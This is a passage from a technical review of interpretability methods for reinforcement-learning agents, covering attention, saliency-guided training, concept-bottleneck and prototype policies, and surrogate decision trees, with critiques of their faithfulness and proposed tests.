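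Overlapping views and memory can both copy information from faint locations into bright ones, so removing the faint locations would not expose either problem. A researcher could instead move an enemy in a dark part of the screen, let the game redraw the frame and hold the attention weights at their original values. If the action changes, the policy uses something that the displayed weights leave out. Running the test first with both memories cleared and then with them intact would separate the effect of overlapping views from that of memory.

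### Choosing a few patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used hard selection, so the controller receives nothing from most of the image. Their method cuts the frame into overlapping patches and uses keys and queries to compute attention weights between them. It adds up the weights each patch receives, keeps the patches with the highest totals and discards the rest. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), which reused the design, describes the controller as an LSTM that acts on the coordinates of the top ten patches.

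Sorting and discarding patches gives no usable gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent by evolution, a trial-and-error search over its parameters. With fewer than 4,000 parameters, the agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game (the usual threshold for solving it is 900) and 1,125 in a game about dodging fireballs (the usual threshold is 750). They also report that it coped with changes to irrelevant parts of the scene that made conventional agents fail.

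"Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents" calls such policies "directly interpretable in pixel space", since the map marks exactly the patches that the controller uses. But the voting step that selects them reads every patch in the frame. Suppose a fireball appears in one corner and changes the votes, so that a piece of blank wall enters the top ten. The controller could learn to dodge whenever that piece of wall is selected. The map would then highlight the wall but not the fireball that caused the move. The choice of patches can carry a lot of information, since there are about 10²⁴ ways to choose ten of 256 patches in order.

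Nothing suggests that Tang and colleagues' agent learned such a code, and its highlighted patches mostly followed road edges, fireballs and monsters, but the design alone doesn't rule it out. To measure how much the agent depends on the discarded patches, researchers could change them and record whether the selection and the action change.

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with segments that roughly follow the objects. It reports a score of 910 in the racing game, significantly better than its own patch-based baseline, though Tang and colleagues originally reported 914 with patches. Segments are easier to name than squares, but the agent still has to process all of them to select among them.

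*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) addressed the leak more directly in a driving network by combining attention with a limit on the information the model can use. Ordinary attention made the network less accurate, while the combined version produced sparser maps and slightly improved accuracy. Such a limit reduces how much information can reach the action by other routes, but only a test on the trained network can show whether any still does.

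### The dispute over attention weights

Language model researchers have argued about the same issue. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

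In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether a trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to keep the predictions and change the attention, the alternatives were harder to find. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. But on some of the datasets, a network with equal attention weights did about as well as one with learned weights, so the learned weights could not have explained much there.

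Neither paper studied game-playing agents, but their experiments are easy to adapt. A researcher could give every location the same attention weight in 200 frames and count how often the action changes. If it changed in only five frames, the map would explain little about why the agent acts, however sensible it looked. A high count would show that the weights matter, but the leaks through overlapping views and memory could still be present.

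### Training the map itself

Instead of adding attention, researchers can compute an ordinary saliency map during training and change the policy to suit it. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two extra training goals. At each step, they make a map of the Q-value and keep only the brightest pixels, which gives a mask M of ones and zeros. The first goal is to reduce

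L = [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a)]²

If the Q-value is 10 for the full image and 7 with everything outside the mask blacked out, the loss is the squared difference, 9. Training lowers this loss by making the Q-value depend mainly on the pixels that the mask keeps. For the second goal, an extra branch of the network predicts the mask from an altered version of the image. This makes the shared layers more likely to encode which pixels matter even when the scene looks different.

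Bertoin and colleagues report much better performance than earlier methods on a benchmark that adds visual distractions to simulated control tasks. This is useful evidence that the policy doesn't depend on the background, since an agent that did should do badly when the background changes. It is weaker evidence about the saliency map, because part of the improvement may come from training on altered images, which tends to make networks less sensitive to backgrounds even without saliency.

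The method assumes that the first maps are "reasonably good", since training strengthens whatever they highlight. Bertoin and colleagues made them with guided backpropagation, which failed the weight-randomisation test on image classifiers. A poor map could still become more accurate, because training changes the policy to fit it. But the policy might then depend on strong edges because the map highlighted them rather than because the task required them.

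A low loss means that the Q-value for the masked image is close to the Q-value for the full one. However, the mask comes from the full image, so its outline can carry information about the pixels it removes, much as the choice of patches can in Tang and colleagues' agent, and the network might learn to use that information.

Bertoin and colleagues also present the predicted mask as an explanation that is available while the agent runs, without extra computation. The agent does not use the branch that predicts the mask to choose its actions, so deleting that branch after training would not change the agent's behavior. The mask is therefore a prediction of a saliency map. It may predict the map badly, or it may accurately predict an unfaithful map.

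### Whether a tidier map is more faithful

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that answers questions about images, not a game or robot policy, and rewards its saliency map directly. The model earns reward for a correct answer, for the right format and for the share of saliency that falls inside a box people have drawn around the relevant part of the image. If 30 per cent of the saliency is inside the box, that part of the reward is 0.3.

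The share inside the box rose from 19 per cent in the original model to 30 per cent after training. The brightest point fell inside the box in 39 per cent of cases, up from 24 per cent. A model trained without the saliency reward reached 25 and 33 per cent on these two measures, so roughly half of each gain came from other parts of the training. The saliency reward also seems to have improved the answers, by an average of 1.5 percentage points over nine benchmarks.

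The model was trained to increase the first of these measures, so its rise shows that the training worked but not that the maps became more faithful. Gong and colleagues did run deletion and insertion tests, in which their maps were usually among the best, but only on a base model that had not been trained with the saliency reward. They also acknowledge that the maps "may not be the most faithful ones", because the maps count only each image region's direct contribution to the output. Indirect contributions may be small in an ordinary model, but a model rewarded for tidy direct contributions could learn to pass background information through indirect routes. The map would then improve even though the model still used the background. Repeating the deletion and insertion tests after training with the saliency reward would help to detect this.

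A map can become tidier because the policy now uses less of the image, or because the map now misses more of what the policy uses. Changing the image can show which has happened. Suppose that before training, replacing the background changes the policy's action in 60 of 200 frames, and that training halves the saliency on the background. If replacing the background then changes the action in only 10 frames, the policy depends less on the background, as the map suggests. If it still changes the action in 60 frames, the tidier map is less faithful than the old one.

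### Policies that write out their reasons

Some recent robot policies write a few sentences of reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving policies that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then plot a path. They call the reasons mechanistically faithful if the camera image affects the path only through the written steps, so that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the steps be consistent with the scene, one another and the path. It is easier to measure, but Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could write consistent reasons and compute its path some other way.

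Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether a driving policy's stated reasons were consistent with its path, and used its verdicts as a reward. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of the policy's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a policy rewarded mainly for matching an expert's path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32. Google's Gemini model both labelled the second model's training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's criteria for consistency. In 66 scenes with an artificial hazard added, the reasons and the path both responded properly in 7.6 per cent of cases, against 4.6 per cent for an existing driving model. That is about five scenes against three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of these scores measures whether the path changes when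 someone rewrites the reasons.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) came closer to that test with a language model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Asking for reasons changed the policy itself. When it gave reasons, the model spoke at 23.2 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9 per cent, but it missed 57.9 per cent of the useful moments to speak, up from 2.6 per cent. To test whether the model used its reasons, Mendi and Bent cut them short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. After allowing for this, the content of the reasons had a modest but reliable influence. Rewarding the model when its decision depended on completing its reasons did not measurably increase that influence, probably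 because the reward did not distinguish between content and format.

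## Policies that decide through concepts or prototypes

A policy that writes out its reasons may still compute its action some other way. Other designs prevent this with a bottleneck layer that turns the image into readable quantities, and they choose the action from those quantities alone. The quantities can be concepts, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball, or similarities between the current situation and a few stored examples.

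### One decision in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues built the Pong agent whose decision rule exposed its dependence on the opponent's paddle. They call the design a successive concept bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. It works in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects, each with a type, a size, a colour, and its current and previous positions.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
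3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds until it reaches an action.

Neural networks are easier than trees to train by reinforcement learning, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small network to choose actions from the relations. They then used an existing method, VIPER, to copy the network into a tree, which played the games. In one Skiing frame, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

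In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles. Suppose the rule is to move up if the opponent's paddle is more than 5 pixels higher than the agent's. With the agent's paddle at height 60, the opponent's at 85 and the ball at 83, the difference is 25, so the agent moves up. It appears to be tracking the ball, because the ball is also above its paddle. But if the ball drops to 30 while the opponent stays at 85, the agent still moves up and misses.

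To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, so a rule of the same form now has to use the ball instead. In the example, the agent first moves up because the ball is 23 pixels above the paddle, and later moves down because the ball is 30 pixels below it. The repaired agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong, they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the unrepaired agents.

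Despite their readable design, the unrepaired concept agents fell to the level of random play when the opponent disappeared, just as the deep agents did. Someone had to read the rule and notice that it was odd. The repair was then simple and its effect on the decision was certain, because the tree had no other source of information about the opponent.

### Scores against deep agents

Delfosse and colleagues trained concept agents and ordinary deep agents on nine games. "Guided" agents had unnecessary concepts removed and, in some games, received extra rewards:

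| Game | Concepts, unguided | Concepts, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
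| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

They conclude that concept agents do at least as well as deep agents in every game. That is roughly true of the unguided agents, but the guided ones did clearly worse in Boxing.

The deep agents were also weak baselines. Delfosse and colleagues' own deep agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games. The comparison used a newer version, which repeats the previous action a quarter of the time regardless of the agent's choice, and they trained the deep agents for it without reward clipping, a common aid. The concept agents faced the same conditions, so the comparison is even in that respect, but it does not show that concepts match the best a deep network can do.

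A more serious difference is that the concept agents never had to find objects on the screen. Their object lists came from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the console's memory. To imitate a real detector's errors, Delfosse and colleagues removed objects 5 per cent of the time and added random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably, but the agents in this test still used the small network instead of the tree. A tree may be more fragile, since a 3-pixel error can push a distance across a threshold and change the action.

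Extra rewards also complicate the comparison, because the guided agents trained with them and the deep agents did not. In Skiing, the unguided agents scored the same as the deep ones, so concepts alone brought no improvement. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for being between the flags, but it stopped there, so they had to add a reward for speed. In Kangaroo, a reward for moving towards the joey led the guided agents to complete the level instead of punching monkeys. Readable concepts made these rewards easy to write.

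### Deciding by resemblance

Concept agents need a person to specify which objects and relations matter. Prototypes need less specification because they are whole situations from the agent's experience. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which adds prototypes to an already trained policy.

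Such a policy typically has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers z, and a final layer that computes the action from z. PW-Net keeps the encoder frozen and replaces the final layer with comparisons. For driving, people might choose a frame of a sharp bend as a prototype for steering and a frame of a straight road for accelerating. The output for action i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

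where pᵢⱼ is the encoding of the action's j-th prototype, zᵢⱼ is the encoding of the current state compared with it, and Wᵢⱼ is a weight set by hand. If d is the distance between the two encodings, the similarity is

sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the encodings are identical. For example, with ε = 0.01, a squared distance of 0.09 to a "brake" prototype gives a similarity of 2.39, and a squared distance of 4 to an "accelerate" prototype gives 0.22. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, the policy favours braking. A user can see from the "brake" prototype which past situation the policy matched to the present one.

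Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and is hard to do at all for a simulated humanoid with 17 controls and no picture. Vamshi and Yang (2026) automated the choice in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They record the agent's encoded states and actions, then train a small network that brings states with the same action together and separates states with different ones, while keeping nearby states close. The network also learns one representative point per action, and the real state nearest to that point becomes the prototype.

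These are average rewards from their comparison. The last column shows a variant of PW-Net that learns its prototypes and its actions at the same time:

| Task | Original policy | PW-Net | Automatic selection | Learned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| LunarLander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |

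Adding fixed prototypes barely lowered performance, while learning them jointly lowered it substantially. The difference between 10.7 and 15.0 in Pong is less reliable because Vamshi and Yang took PW-Net's results for Pong and CarRacing from the 2023 paper and reran only the original policies, although they describe the comparison as fully controlled.

Automatic selection also has to sort continuous actions into classes. Vamshi and Yang label each state by its strongest control and ignore the sign, so a hard push forwards and a hard push backwards on a robot's joint fall into the same class, and one prototype has to represent both. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) reports that prototypes designed with human experience did better than learned ones.

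### Predicting when the car will fail

In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Nets improved people's task performance and made their trust better match what the agent could do, compared with both unexplained policies and "standard interpretability approaches". Vamshi and Yang describe the study as showing that hand-picked prototypes help people predict an agent's successes and failures.

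Vamshi and Yang then tested their automatic prototypes on CarRacing with two groups of 25 people. One group saw a prototype image for each action. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups viewed the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the car drove safely, and ten from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed.

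The groups gave similar ratings to the ordinary scenes. In the modified scenes, the prototype group's ratings were closer to the truth, while the other group tended to overestimate safety. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures, but they report no significance test for the difference.

Another, simpler explanation is that participants recognised unfamiliar roads without understanding the policy. That would have given them the right answers, because every ordinary scene was safe and every modified one ended in failure. The prototypes showed one group what a familiar road looked like, while the comparison group had no such pictures. A third group, shown ordinary frames with no mention of actions or prototypes, could have tested this explanation. If that group predicted failures equally well, the benefit would have come from seeing normal roads. Including some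 unfamiliar roads that the car handled safely would also have helped to test it.

People rated the automatic prototype for acceleration about as representative as the hand-picked one, and slightly preferred the hand-picked prototypes for the other actions. These ratings measure whether an image looks to people like a typical example of an action, so they are evidence of plausibility.

### Copying a policy afterwards

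A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a trained policy and that people read instead of the policy. Like the built-in designs, it may be a tree or a set of prototypes, but the original policy still chooses its actions without it.

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced one such method, SILVER, in 2025 for simple control tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari. A convolutional network reduces the frames to 16 numbers, and the method computes each number's Shapley value for the policy's decision. It uses these values to sort the states into one cluster per action, then finds a state roughly midway between each pair of clusters. The original policy supplies the action for each boundary state, and a tree or regression learns to reproduce those actions. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions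 give 36 pairs of clusters, so the tree or regression learns from only 36 states.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and fits the surrogate to every state recorded in 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the policy depends on.

Both papers judge the copy by its fidelity score, the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

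F = (states with the same action) / (all states tested)

If the models choose the same action in 180 of 200 states, F is 0.9. The word "fidelity" is misleading here because the score measures only whether the actions match, not how each model chose them.

### The same action for different reasons

Suppose a driving policy brakes whenever the traffic light is red, and a surrogate brakes whenever the car ahead has stopped. In 100 recorded states, every red light has a stopped car in front of it:

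| Situation | Recorded states | Policy | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, stopped car ahead | 20 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Green light, clear road | 80 | Drives | Drives |
| Red light, clear road | 0 | Brakes | Drives |
| Green light, stopped car ahead | 0 | Drives | Brakes |

The surrogate's fidelity score is 100 per cent, yet its explanation of the braking is wrong. Someone relying on it would not know that the policy would drive into a stopped car when the light is green. Recording more ordinary driving would reveal the surrogate's error only if the recordings included one of the missing combinations. An engineer could instead create those combinations in a simulator and compare the two models there.

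A surrogate can also score highly because the policy's actions are easy to predict. Qian, Guo and Zhao's A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so any surrogate could match it perfectly, and they rightly treat the result as uninformative. A policy that changes its action in only 10 per cent of states poses a similar problem, because a surrogate that always repeats the policy's last action would score 90 per cent while missing every change.

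Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, tested this directly. Their surrogate chooses actions by similarity to prototypes, like PW-Net, but it learns from recordings of an agent's play and needs no access to the agent's network. They measured agreement over 10,000 ordinary states and again at moments when the agent had just changed its action:

| Game | Agreement, all states | Agreement when the action changes |
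|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% |
| Super Mario Bros., level 1-1 | 93% | 94% |
| Super Mario Bros., level 8-3 | 95% | 89% |

In Pong and Seaquest, the surrogate was wrong about three times as often at the moments of change. People are most likely to ask about those moments, so a surrogate should have a separate score for them.

How often a surrogate agrees with the original policy also doesn't determine how well it plays. In the study by Qian and Zhao, one surrogate matched the original in 82.9 per cent of states and played badly, while another matched in only 54.7 per cent and outscored the original. Qian and colleagues found something similar in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78 per cent of states but earned only 46 per cent of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73 per cent and earned 198 per cent.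 A few mistakes just before touchdown can matter more than many mistakes high above the ground, and a surrogate that differs from a poor policy may improve on it.

A surrogate that plays better than the original policy might make a good replacement, but it is still a poor description of the original. If the engineer deploys a surrogate tree, though, people can read the policy that chooses the actions. The SCoBot, for example, acts using a tree that began as a copy of a small network, so reading the tree explains the SCoBot's decisions rather than the network's.

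ProtoX also shows how easily a reader can mistake an explanation of the surrogate for one of the agent. Ragodos and colleagues trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. The surrogate matched the moment before the collision to a scene with no obstacles. The researchers masked patches of that scene, found that only the sky seemed to affect the similarity, and concluded that the agent behaved badly because it looked only at the sky. But the masking measured only the surrogate's similarity score. A surrogate can easily copy an agent that always runs right by using any part of the picture, so it may have relied on the sky while the agent used something else or nothing at all. Changing the sky in the agent's input would have tested their conclusion.

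### Reading a tree of unnamed features

Qian and Zhao gave a decision tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man agent to 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning. Participants saw game states and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy and response times, and after four trials asked them how much they trusted the tree.

The tree's inputs were the 16 numbers from the convolutional network, which have no names. One decision starts by checking that feature 12 is below about 14,173, then that feature 4 is below 2,305 and feature 2 below 6,695, and ends at action 7. Someone could follow these steps correctly without having seen Ms. Pac-Man. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the tree's action, whether or not the original agent would have done the same. Everyone used the tree, so there was no comparison group. Qian and Zhao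 say that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but this design can show only that people can follow a tree. They acknowledge that the features lack meaning and plan to use vision-language models to give them meaning.

*ReShap* reports a larger study of the same kind, with 50 people, but it seems to have tested the tree from the earlier paper instead of the new one. The study's questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the earlier tree. The new tree first checks features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds between about 1 and 20. The trees printed in *ReShap* also stop after three levels to keep them legible, but the fidelity scores and returns are for the full trees. Readers therefore see a simplified version of a tree that is itself a copy of the policy, and nobody has reported how well that version agrees with the policy.

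LunarLander is a better candidate for such a study because its features are physical quantities. In one example, the tree fires the main engine because the craft is descending too fast and is not rotating much. A person can check whether that makes sense and predict what would happen if the craft were descending more slowly.

### Whether the readable part means what it seems to mean

A SCoBot or a PW-Net computes its action as a fixed function of readable quantities, so changing the image can change the action only by changing those quantities. This is an advantage over a saliency map or a surrogate, but it is still uncertain whether the quantities mean what people think they mean.

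This is hardest to establish for prototypes. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, forcing an agent to use prototypes makes its reasoning clear. But PW-Net replaces only the last step, which probably explains why it loses so little performance, and the encoder that determines which states count as similar is the same opaque network as before. If a Breakout agent's encoder responded mostly to planted hint pixels, two frames with the same hints would have similar encodings. A user who saw the ball in the same place in both frames would naturally assume that the ball made them similar.

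Sometimes the matched situations look nothing alike. ProtoX treats a hole and a green pipe as similar because Mario jumps over both. Ragodos and colleagues want this "scenario similarity" because it prompts people to consider what the situations have in common. But the surrogate doesn't show what that is, and a user may invent an explanation. In Seaquest, some prototypes showed the submarine firing at nothing, because the expert agent shot at enemies before they came into view.

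Image classifiers have the same difficulty. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to judge the prototypes of two well-known designs. They rated 27 per cent of the prototypes in one design and 20 per cent in the other as fully useful for identifying the class. Users of a prototype policy may need a saliency map of the similarity score to find out what the match depends on, and that map would need the same checks as any other.

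Concepts have more consistent meanings when fixed formulas compute them. A vertical distance of 23 pixels means the same thing in every frame, provided the object extractor is right. If the extractor mistakes a bullet for the ball, the explanation "the ball is 23 pixels higher" is faithful to what the policy used but false about the game. A user therefore has to check the extracted objects against the screen as well as read the rule.

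Information can also leak through a concept whose value the network learns. If training adjusts a network's score for "enemy nearby" to increase reward, the network could learn to output 0.91 when the enemy is on the left and 0.94 when it is on the right, and a later layer could use the difference to choose a direction. The user would see "enemy nearby" in both cases. Delfosse and colleagues remove this incentive by keeping object extraction separate from policy training. They also leave out the "residual" layer that Zabounidis and colleagues made optional in a 2023 concept model for several agents. That layer passes unnamed information directly to the part that chooses actions, so a policy that used it would no longer have a true bottleneck.

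Even when the concepts are sound, the step that turns them into an action has to be readable. Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distances and left only basic object properties. Agents that chose actions with a neural network then did noticeably worse in one game out of nine, while agents that used trees did worse in six. The network could compute distances itself, in a way a reader can't see. Readable inputs therefore don't make a policy readable if a network combines them, but a tree depends heavily on someone supplying the right relations.

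A tree can also be too large to understand. Ragodos and colleagues limited VIPER's trees to ten levels, but the trees still had thousands of nodes and matched the original agents in only 45 per cent of states in Pong and 31 per cent in Seaquest. A person can follow the ten comparisons such a tree makes for one frame without understanding the policy as a whole.

The concept designs are also less general. Delfosse and colleagues say their objects and relations don't cover Ms. Pac-Man, because the agent has to find its way through a maze. To guide the agent, someone has to choose concepts separately for each game, and without that guidance the number of relations grows quickly. Training an unguided agent on Seaquest took about 25 hours, compared with 11 for the deep agent and 9 for the guided one. In a street scene with hundreds of objects, someone would have to decide in advance what the policy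 may take into account, and the policy could not respond to anything left out, even if it was important.

### Saliency maps and built-in explanations compared

The clearest way to find out which kind of explanation helps people more would be to give both kinds to similar people for the same task. The CarRacing study and the two tree-reading studies didn't do this. Kenny and colleagues may have come closer, since "standard interpretability approaches" could include saliency maps, but the phrase doesn't establish this.

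The tank-game experiment partly compares saliency maps with a built-in explanation. Its agent acted on the total of the gains and losses shown in the reward bars, so the bars are arguably built in. The bars significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent, while the maps helped only marginally. This doesn't show that bars are better than maps, because each result compares having one explanation with not having it. The bars also give a different kind of information from concepts or prototypes.

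Comparing results across separate studies would not settle the matter, because the participants had different tasks. Students in the Breakout survey judged which of two agents was more robust, participants in the CarRacing study judged whether a car would drive safely, and those in the tree studies were asked to follow a tree. Each study can show whether a particular explanation helped with a particular question, but not whether prototypes would have revealed the hint pixels or whether saliency maps would have warned people about the unfamiliar roads.

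Researchers can compare saliency maps with built-in explanations directly, because they can also make saliency maps of a PW-Net or a SCoBot. Every participant could then judge the same policy, so differences in skill between policies would not affect the result. One group would see the maps, another the built-in explanation, and a third neither. For the Pong agent that follows its opponent, the built-in explanation would show a rule about the two paddles, while the map would probably highlight both paddles and the ball. The study could measure how many people in each group correctly predict what happens when the opponent stands still.
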